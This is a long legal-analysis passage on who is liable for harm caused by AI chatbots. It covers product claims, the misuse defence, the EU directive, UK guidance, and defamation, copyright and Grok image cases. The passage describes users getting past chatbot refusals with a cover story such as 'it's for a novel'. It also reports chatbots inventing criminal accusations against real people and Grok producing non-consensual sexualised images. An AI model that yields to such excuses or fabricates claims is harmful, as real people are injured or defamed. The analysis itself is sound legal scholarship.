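Strict products liability applies only to products. The leading ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following months of talking to AI characters on the app Character.AI. In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true at that stage and made no finding about what caused the death.

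The defendants argued that the app was a service, not a product. The judge accepted that courts do not generally classify ideas, words and images as products, but distinguished these from the app that delivers them. Florida already had a case on this point, in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of the Lyft app for distracting the driver. Garcia's objections to the characters' sexual messages and remarks about suicide concerned content, but she also objected to the app's design. She alleged that it did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

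The judge also held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. Her claim against Google survived partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and the computing infrastructure that the app needed. Alleging only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to Google's public research would not have been enough.

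In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman argues that the app can't be separated from its expression, because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design choices are expression protected by the First Amendment, and that products liability should cover only physical goods. The first objection is strongest for safeguards that screen content. A court can assess an age check without reading any messages, but whether a filter should have blocked a poison recipe depends on what the recipe contained.

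In older cases about books, liability depended heavily on what the court compared the book to. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher strictly liable for the book's contents. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot's answer resembles an encyclopedia entry, but the software computes it on demand for one reader, much as an instrument produces a measurement.

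Garcia's case settled in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reads the ruling as extending to chatbots an approach courts had already taken to social media, which looks at how a design feature works and ignores the label on the whole service. Companies still contest this. In the ChatGPT cases that California's courts coordinated in February 2026, OpenAI's filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review lists the question as unsettled. In another suit over a suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product claims, according to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

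One earlier ruling helps the companies. According to Dechert, a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed a product claim against TikTok and YouTube in Bogard v. TikTok (February 2025), holding that product liability law did not cover how they moderated content. An AI company could argue that its output filters are also content moderation. But those platforms were moderating other people's videos, while the AI company's filter screens what its own model wrote.

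Claimants can avoid the dispute over whether there is a product by suing in negligence, which does not require one. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed young users. A separate question is whether chatbots are covered by Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for other people's content.

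A claimant who wins may still be unable to collect. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). This makes claims against a solvent component supplier more valuable.

### The misuse defence, step by step

OpenAI pleaded misuse in Raine v. OpenAI, one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. To defeat a product claim with this defence, a company usually has to show more than that the user broke its rules. If the shop's terms forbid customers to ask how to hurt people, a customer who asks anyway has misused the chatbot in the everyday sense, but the legal question is whether the company should have expected that use. Chair manufacturers know that people stand on chairs, and a printed instruction not to is evidence that they know.

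Some companies argue that they are not liable because the user altered the product. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety guard of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew how the plant used such machines. The court said manufacturers need not make safety features that are impossible to circumvent. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), the same court held that the manufacturer of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn people about using it without its guard. New Jersey's Supreme Court was stricter on manufacturers in Soler v. Castmaster (1984), holding that a foreseeable alteration does not necessarily protect them.

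A person who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards has done something close to cutting the hole in the safety gate in Robinson. The developer can argue that the dangerous version is no longer its product. Someone who types a cover story into a chatbot has not altered it, because replying to whatever text users enter is its ordinary function. Robinson is therefore a better precedent for developers of downloadable models than for companies that run a chatbot on their own servers.

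When a foreseeable misuse leads to an injury through another person's crime, the company will argue that the crime is a superseding cause. Courts again consider whether the crime was foreseeable. In Price v. Blaine Kern Artista (1995), an entertainer in Nevada was wearing a huge caricature mask of George Bush when somebody pushed him from behind. He said that the mask's weight injured his neck as he fell and that a harness would have prevented the injury. Nevada's Supreme Court held that the push did not automatically protect the mask's manufacturer from liability, because a jury could find that a hostile reaction to a political caricature was foreseeable. Under the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, if the likelihood of someone's misconduct is what makes the defendant's behaviour negligent, that misconduct does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime.

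States differ on who bears the burden of proof. In some, the claimant has to prove that the use was reasonably foreseeable as part of proving the defect. In others, the company has to prove misuse as a defence. California's standard jury instruction requires the company to show that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that falls short of this standard can still reduce the award under comparative fault.

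The misuse defence depends more on what the company expected than on what the user intended, because a defect is a property of the design, and the company settles the design before it knows who will use it. A jury might well find it extraordinary that a customer poured the chatbot's drain mixture into a fish tank to clear the algae, even though the customer meant no harm. Someone who asks how to poison a lodger does mean great harm, but the company expected such requests, which is why it trained the model to refuse them. The user's intent matters more later, when the court considers superseding cause and divides the fault.

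### Circumvention that companies test for

A claimant will argue that a company cannot call circumvention unforeseeable when it pays safety testers to attempt it. The Garcia ruling gives this argument some support. The judge held that alleged internal reports on the dangers of Google's models supported a plausible inference that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. If internal research can suggest what a company actually knew, it can more easily show what the company should have foreseen.

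The company can reply that it foresaw that users would get around its safeguards, but not the wording this user found. A lock manufacturer hires lockpickers to test its locks, and few people would hold it responsible for every burglary. If courts treat each test report as an admission of fault, companies will have a reason to test less. Goldman makes a related point about Google, that the early concerns prove little if somebody later dealt with them.

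The reply about wording is weak, because courts do not generally require a defendant to foresee exactly how an injury happens. Nobody predicted who would push the entertainer. The lock comparison is also flawed, since a lock manufacturer cannot easily improve a lock already on somebody's door, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot can change the safeguards for every user at once.

The worry about discouraging tests is more serious, though the law already reduces it a little. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a repair after the injury to prove that the product was defective, so a company can fix a weakness without supplying proof of the defect. The rule does not cover tests the company ran before the injury. But a company that does no testing has no evidence of care, and a jury can still find the misuse foreseeable from published accounts of other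 people doing it.

A company that tested its chatbot for ways around the safeguards should usually be unable to claim that nobody could have expected a user to get around them. Its better argument is that no reasonable design would have stopped this user. If the user got past the safeguards by saying "it's for a novel", and testers had reported that trick six months earlier, a claimant can point to an obvious alternative design. If the user worked for four days and combined several new techniques, the only safer design might be one that also refused thousands of nurses and novelists with legitimate requests. Test records can help either side, depending on what the testers found and what the company did about it.

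### The EU directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new product liability law, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, while American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product. According to the preamble, the definition covers AI systems and software that people use over the internet. A company is liable without fault for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data.

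The preamble also excludes information as such, for example the content of an e-book, which leaves a gap. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old directive in a 2021 case against an Austrian newspaper, Krone. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company can argue that its answers are information too. The claimant can reply that a person wrote the newspaper's error and the paper only carried it, while a dangerous chatbot answer comes from the software itself, which the directive covers.

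Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider, among other things, the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning and the needs of its intended users. Under the preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. This clearly protects a distracted customer, but it is much less clear that it covers someone determined to poison another person. The company will argue that nobody is entitled to expect software to withstand such a user.

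Under Article 9, a claimant whose evidence makes the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The company can ask for the claimant's evidence in turn. Under Article 10, the claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose required evidence or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. They will matter most to a claimant who cannot explain why a model produced a bad answer.

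Under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the company's liability to the victim, although the company may be able to recover money from the third party under national law. The preamble gives the example of a hacker who exploits a security weakness that makes a product less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Getting past a chatbot's safeguards resembles this, but Article 13 helps the victim only if they first establish that the chatbot was less safe than people were entitled to expect.

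### The UK statement

English law has no equivalent reform. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, published its final statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement covers only harms that are not deliberate. Mills & Reeve point out that it does not bind the courts but expect it to influence judges.

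The taskforce distinguishes between harm caused by a bad actor's misuse of an AI system and harm the system causes autonomously. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a developer or deployer could be liable for autonomous harm unless it was unforeseeable, but is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse. There are exceptions if the AI was obviously dangerous, or if the company had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce as saying that the more general the system's purpose, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" for liability.

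The exception for dangerous systems draws on an older rule. English courts rarely hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong, but they may do so if the defendant created a source of danger that others were likely to exploit. In Smith v Littlewoods (1987), Lord Goff gave the example of someone who keeps the fireworks for a village fête in an unlocked shed, where mischievous boys get at them and burn down a neighbour's house. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable on this basis for building a system without suitable safeguards, knowing the harm it could do if misused, but expects such cases to be rare.

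To explain why, the taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer who knows that some customers will use the knives in violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misuse of an AI model could cause far more serious and widespread harm. They also note that in Begum v Maran (2021) the Court of Appeal found it arguable that a shipbroker was responsible for a source of danger after selling a ship that was likely to go to Bangladesh's hazardous scrapyards. But they agree that liability would be very rare for general-purpose models, since English courts are reluctant to recognise duties to an indefinite class of people.

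A company that runs a chatbot also has more control over its product than a knife manufacturer, which has no contact with the knife after the sale and cannot make one that blocks harmful uses. The company processes every message, can refuse it, and can close the account. The taskforce's exception for a company with the power to prevent misuse fits a chatbot company much better than it fits a developer whose model people download and run themselves.

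An innocent user faces different obstacles. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but the taskforce thinks it will generally cover AI only as part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is to review how the Act treats pure software. For now, a person injured by a chatbot's advice normally has to prove negligence unless they have a contract. The taskforce considers a duty of care more likely for the developer of a narrow application than for the developer of the general model beneath it. If the injured person ignored instructions or failed to step in when errors appeared, contributory negligence can reduce the damages in England, whereas in a few American states it bars the claim completely.

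English claimants have no statutory presumption like the one in Article 10. The taskforce suggests that courts could draw inferences against a company that failed to keep records, and that experts could rerun a system with different inputs or guardrails to test causation.

### Two customers under three laws

The same shop and chatbot can show how much these rules differ. Suppose the AI company supplies the model and the loss in each case is 100,000 in the local currency.

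In the first case, a customer asks how to clear a drain, follows the chatbot's advice at home and breathes the gas. The court thinks the customer was 20% to blame for not reading the bottles. In the United States, the shop and the AI company will argue that the advice was words, as in the mushroom case, and the customer will point to the missing check on pairs of chemicals. If the customer proves a defect or negligence, misuse is a poor defence, because the shop intended customers to ask its chatbot about things like drains. The award is 80,000 in most states and nothing in the few that still apply the old rule of contributory negligence.

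Under the EU directive, the customer doesn't have to prove negligence. A shop that markets the chatbot under its own name can count as its manufacturer, and the AI company can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the customer can collect the whole award from either. Article 13 allows the court to reduce the award to 80,000 for the customer's fault. In England, the customer has to show that the shop or the AI company was negligent. This is easier to show against the shop, because it chose the task and could have checked its own stock list. If the customer succeeds, the award would again be 80,000, but a company that wasn't negligent would owe nothing.

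In the second case, a customer asks how to make a neighbour ill. The chatbot refuses twice. The customer then says the question is for a novel, gets the recipe and uses it to injure the neighbour. The customer is liable under all three laws but has no money. The neighbour has done nothing wrong, so the claim is for the full 100,000.

In the United States, the neighbour may find factual causation hardest to prove. If the labels on the bottles listed what not to mix, the customer probably would have managed without the chatbot. If the recipe was hard to find, the neighbour can argue that the model should keep refusing when given a flimsy excuse, and that the company foresaw the request because it had trained the model to refuse it. If the jury accepts this and assigns 90% of the fault to the customer and 10% to the companies, the companies owe 10,000 of the 100,000 loss under simple several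 liability. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses but only severally for pain and suffering. If 60,000 of the loss is medical bills and lost wages, the companies owe that 60,000 plus 10% of the remaining 40,000, or 64,000.

Clear proof of the customer's malice can increase what a company pays. In Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997), a man shot in a shop's car park sued over its poor security, and Florida's Supreme Court refused to let the defendants reduce their share by assigning fault to the gunman. It reasoned that a person whose negligence lets a crime happen should not shift the cost onto the criminal. Florida's legislature has since changed the rule for claims against property owners. If a court applied the same reasoning to the chatbot, the companies would owe the full 100,000.

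The EU result is closer to all or nothing. The neighbour must show that a safeguard that can be bypassed with a two-line excuse is less than the public is entitled to expect, and that the failure helped cause the injury. If the neighbour shows both, Article 13 prevents the companies from reducing the award because of the customer's crime. They owe 100,000 and can seek a contribution from the penniless customer. If the court finds no defect, they owe nothing. The neighbour was not party to the conversation, so Article 9 may be the only way to obtain a record of the refusals.

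In England, the neighbour would probably lose against both companies, given the taskforce's view that misuse of a general-purpose system rarely makes its developer liable. The neighbour's best argument would be that whoever ran the chatbot could and should have stopped this customer after the second refusal. If a court agreed, the neighbour could claim the full loss from that company even though the customer was more to blame, because English law generally lets a victim recover in full from any wrongdoer responsible for the same damage.

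## Court cases in which the output itself is the harm

In the poisoning example, the recipe hurt nobody until the customer used it. Other outputs can do harm without anyone acting on them. A false accusation can damage its subject once somebody reads it, a copied song lyric can infringe copyright as soon as it appears on the screen, and a fake nude picture humiliates the person it depicts. When the victims sue, the AI companies often argue that whoever typed the prompt is responsible, and the two sides then dispute what that person was trying to get.

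### A journalist who did not believe the output

Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights website, wrote the prompts in Walters v. OpenAI, a Georgia defamation case. In May 2023 he wanted a summary of a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose board he sat on, had just filed against Washington State's attorney general. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the conversations. Riehl first pasted in passages from the court filing and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation and pasted in a link instead. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet. Riehl entered the link again with no other text, and ChatGPT produced a summary of an imaginary lawsuit about embezzlement at the foundation. When he asked again, the summary named Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of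 Riehl's, as the defendant.

OpenAI stressed that Riehl had kept pushing after the first reply, but he was pushing for an accurate summary of a document he already had, so the accusation was an accidental harmful output.

Riehl accepted OpenAI's terms of use, which mention incorrect output, when he opened his account and again when he bought a subscription that day. A line under the text box also warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and he had received invented answers before. He testified that he knew Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer and that the answers were wrong. He looked for news of the case, found nothing, and called the head of the foundation, who told him it was fiction. He never published the accusation. However, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT might be describing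 some other, non-public lawsuit against Walters.

In his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings proved it knew it was circulating falsehoods. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who admits before each story that it might not be true.

In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without checking it, and Riehl himself did not believe it. Second, Walters had not proved fault, even under the negligence standard. He had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and the judge held that releasing a product known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, because treating it as negligent would amount to strict liability. Third, Walters had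 admitted that he suffered no harm. Goldman quotes the decision at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

The Walters decision is a weak guide to cases where a reader believes the accusation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks the result is hard to dispute on these facts, but expects that as people rely on chatbots more, it will become harder to assume that users don't take them literally. Goldman says more bluntly that if the disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is nothing left to litigate.

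### Searches for a lawsuit that did not exist

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a much stronger case. It is suing Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. In its complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), Wolf River alleges that a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit" returned a summary stating that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies in 2022, but never Wolf River. The summary cited four sources, and Wolf River alleges that none of them supported the claim.

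Google could argue that people who add "lawsuit" to a company's name are looking for bad news and so invited the answer. Wolf River replies that Google's autocomplete suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and several variations to people who typed the company's name. One web address in the complaint seems to support this, since it contains both the full search and the shorter text "wolf river", which was probably all the person typed. Google has said publicly that its suggestions reflect real searches, so other people may already have been looking for a lawsuit. Even so, a customer who searches for a lawsuit wants to know whether there is one, and nobody in the case is said to have wanted a false answer.

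Former customers told Wolf River that they had cancelled after searching on Google, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, so they apparently believed what they read. One of them gave up a $150,000 contract, according to *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog. The company put its losses in 2024 at $24.7 million. Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure, according to the blog, so it would not have to prove actual malice.

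In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not rule on the merits, so Wolf River's account of the customers and the losses remains an allegation.

Google has meanwhile relied on its disclaimers in Illinois, telling a federal judge in Chicago in January that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). In September another claim over AI Overviews partly survived a motion to dismiss in that court. The plaintiff, James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired a television drama, says that Google's summaries described him as serving a life sentence, and in one version as the murderer of three women. One of the searches he complains of was about his net worth, not a criminal record. Keene filed an amended complaint in October, alleging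 that the false statements continued long after he had told Google about them (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026).

A German court went further on 28 May 2026, when the Munich regional court held Google directly responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews and barred the company from repeating them, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Autocomplete played a part in this case too. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS) explained in 2026 that Google suggested adding "scam" to the publishers' names, and the summary then wrongly linked them to scams. The injunction is preliminary, and *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported in June that the company would appeal.

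### A claimant who may have written the prompts

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools generated between August and October 2025. The statements accused him of rape, stalking and shooting a man, among other things. Google does not claim that they are true. It argues that Starbuck got them through "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations", and that he has not disclosed his prompts, according to techyes' *Google robby starbuck defamation lawsuit ai chatbot*, which reproduces a report from The Verge.

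The argument matters because defamation requires a statement to reach someone other than its subject. If only Starbuck saw a statement, it was not published in the legal sense, however offensive it was and however innocently he asked. If he was trying to elicit it, that also weakens any inference that other people would receive the same statement.

Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She had to accept Starbuck's allegations as true, and he had alleged enough about other people reading the AI outputs. He said that one woman had asked him whether the assault allegations were real, and that another person believed, from a Google AI tool, that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google agreed to assume, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that question.

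Starbuck's evidence includes the chatbot's alleged admissions that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and was deliberately biased against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google answered that Starbuck cannot describe its AI as a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its figures. This is a good answer, because a chatbot normally has no access to the records of other people's conversations, so such a precise number is probably another invention. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes Adams as finding it too early to rule out that the AI "can review and understand its own programming". Google's records should settle the matter during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

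Starbuck's complaints to the company are better evidence. He complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's lawyers received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 statements is dated 14 August, so Google had already been told that its tools were making things up about him, whoever typed the prompts. But Adams did not know exactly what the letters contained, and Starbuck will need to show that they identified the falsehoods that followed.

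### Prompts written to find copies

In copyright cases, the claimant often writes the prompts to prove that a model can reproduce a protected work. The New York Times did so before suing OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the newspaper's examples. The user complains of being shut out by the paywall and asks for the first paragraph of "Snow Fall", a feature about an avalanche, and ChatGPT provides it. In other examples, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the opening of an article and the model reproduced the text that followed almost word for word.

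OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the New York Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, had used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use, and had often given the model long extracts of the articles it wanted reproduced. OpenAI argued that normal people do not use ChatGPT that way. The Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

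Both sides have a point, because the prompts bear on two different issues. One is whether the model retained the article. The strangeness of the prompt doesn't matter there, because a model that has not retained an article cannot produce its next three paragraphs word for word. The other is how many readers use ChatGPT instead of paying for the newspaper, and a result that took thousands of attempts shows almost nothing about what ordinary readers do. The "Snow Fall" prompt looks much more like something a real reader would type, though it is also an open request for text behind a paywall.

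In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed, including a claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. The Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in Cox made that claim harder to win by requiring proof of intent. Judge Stein had not decided whether the prompts were typical, and the newspaper later obtained an order for records of real users' chats. The combined suits by authors and news publishers were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (November 2026).

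Under the American doctrine of volitional conduct, a company does not directly infringe copyright merely because its machine made a copy on somebody else's command. The doctrine comes from Religious Technology Center v. Netcom (1995), in which an internet provider's computers had automatically copied a user's posts. A federal court in California held that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation". The Ninth Circuit explained in Perfect 10 v. Giganews (2017) that, despite the word "volition", the test is about who directly caused the copying. Similar reasoning protected the cable company in the remote video recorder case.

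Justice Scalia compared a copy shop with a video-on-demand service in his dissent in American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo (2014). He argued that a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers does not directly infringe copyright when a customer copies a book. A video-on-demand service also responds automatically to its customers, but he considered it responsible because it chooses the films on offer.

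An AI company resembles each in some way. Its model responds to whatever the customer types, and the company never decides that a particular reader should get a particular paragraph. But the person who asked for "Snow Fall" did not supply the article, and the text came from a model the company had trained. The copy shop comparison fits better when the user pastes in half an article, but only for that half. American courts have not settled how the doctrine applies to a generated copy.

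In November 2025, the Munich regional court held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's reproduction of lyrics from nine well-known German songs. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had obtained the lyrics with prompts that did little more than name each song and ask for the words. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the person who typed the prompt was responsible for the result. It reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run the service, while such simple prompts determined only which song's lyrics the user wanted. The court also held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception in European copyright law for text and data mining did not cover them. GEMA lost a separate claim about songwriters whose names ChatGPT had attached to garbled lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

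Because the prompts were simple, GEMA could answer the objection that it had coaxed the model, and little in the output could be attributed to the user. An American defendant would stress that the user chose the song, much as the cable customer chose the programme.

A London judge examined how realistic the prompts were in Getty Images v. Stability AI, decided a week before the GEMA case. Getty, a photo agency, had sued the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial it dropped its claims that the training and the generated pictures infringed its copyright, but kept a trade mark claim about pictures in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced the watermarks of Getty and its iStock brand. Stability objected that some of the prompts Getty's side had used to generate examples for the case were contrived, because they used the captions of Getty's own photographs. It also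 argued that the user was responsible for any watermark.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument about users because Stability had trained the model and could control what it was trained on. But she took the objection about prompts seriously and looked for evidence that real users in the United Kingdom would have seen the watermarks. She found enough for some early versions of the model but none for the later ones, and described her findings of infringement as "historic and extremely limited in scope". On copyright, she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal on that point.

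### Grok and the pictures users asked for

Users' wishes were much plainer with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to have Grok edit photographs other people had posted. Users replied to pictures of women and asked Grok to put them in bikinis, to make the bikinis smaller or transparent, or to take the women's clothes off. Grok posted the results in the same public thread. Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026, and found that Grok complied fully with at least 21 of them.

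Users made these requests deliberately, in public and under their own accounts, without any request from the women. Some users may have thought it was a joke, but they plainly wanted the picture.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample of 20,000 images to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group looked at the pictures but not the prompts, so its estimate indicates the scale of the problem but not how many pictures depicted a real person who had not consented, or how many users asked for something milder than they got.

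X held users responsible, announcing in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is a fair warning to users, whose criminal liability does not depend on what xAI did. But the comparison with uploading is a poor defence for the company, because Grok made these pictures and then posted them, whereas an uploaded picture exists before the platform receives it.

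On 9 January X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and days later it announced that it would block edits putting real people in revealing clothes. Reuters then had nine of its reporters test Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. In the first round, Grok produced sexualised pictures in response to 45 of 55 prompts, although the reporters had told it that the people pictured did not consent. The test was artificial, because the reporters had in fact consented and nobody was harmed. But the prompts gave Grok a clear reason to refuse, which most real requests do not.

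Regulators focused on the company. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Both laws require large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, so a user's guilt is not a defence for the platform. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop producing such images, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

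Victims sued as well. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, filed a case in New York in January. She alleges that users had Grok undress her in photographs, including one taken when she was 14, and that this continued after she objected. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring her claim there. St. Clair had an X account, but the terms she accepted as a user do not obviously apply to pictures that strangers requested. Another woman filed a proposed class action in federal court in California.

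In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making sexualised pictures of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. xAI had argued that it could not prevent every abuse and should not be penalised for the acts of malicious users.

Minnesota has made the user's intent largely irrelevant by banning the technology. Its statute prohibits AI tools that add realistic intimate parts to a picture of a person, with penalties of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. A federal judge refused a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing until nearly three months after the law was signed, according to AI Challenge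 Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes his finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state". xAI has appealed. The law remains in force, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), but the judge did not finally decide whether it is constitutional.

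### Whether a prompt makes the output the user's content

Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, gives AI companies in the United States a legal reason to blame the user. It bars anyone from treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information supplied by "another information content provider." If one person libels another on a social network, the victim can sue the writer but not the network. An AI company could therefore try to argue that its user supplied the content by writing the prompt, and that the company merely processed it.

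Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A user and a company can therefore both be content providers for the same picture or sentence, so proving that the user is one does not rule out the company. In Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a company loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The website had required people looking for a flat to state their sex and sexual orientation, and matched them accordingly, so it was not protected for those features. It was still protected for what users chose to write in an open comments box.

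If a user asks a chatbot to write a polished letter accusing a named neighbour of theft, the company has a reasonable claim to immunity for repeating the accusation, because it came from the user. If the chatbot adds that the neighbour spent two years in prison, the company cannot attribute that to the user. Riehl supplied a web link and asked for a summary, and the embezzlement accusation came entirely from ChatGPT. The people searching for Wolf River supplied a name and the word "lawsuit". Google might argue that its summary drew on other people's websites, but that argument is weaker because none of those websites had reported the lawsuit it described.

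The Grok requests are harder cases. The user chose the woman and asked to see her in a bikini, and so contributed to what made the picture unlawful. But Grok drew the body, without which there would have been no fake picture. Under a test of partial responsibility, xAI and the user could both be content providers.

Few companies have argued that Section 230 protects them from liability for their models' output. Neither OpenAI's motion in Walters nor Google's in Starbuck relied on it, perhaps because an adverse ruling would affect everything their models write. In advertising, *Bouck Could Make It Easier to Sue Tech Companies* (Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, 2026) discusses an early-stage ruling in Bouck v. Meta that a platform's generative AI tools for advertisers can make it a creator of the content. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law or copyright claims, so it could not help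 OpenAI against the New York Times. It also offers no protection in courts in Munich or London.

### Early rulings, settlements and missing prompts

Only Walters, GEMA and Getty reached a judgment on evidence. The judges in Starbuck and Keene assumed that the claimants' accounts were true, and neither found that Google had defamed anyone. We can learn even less about liability from settlements. Starbuck also sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot. They settled in August 2025, and Meta hired him as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Meta may have settled because it expected to lose, or only because the deal was cheaper than a trial.

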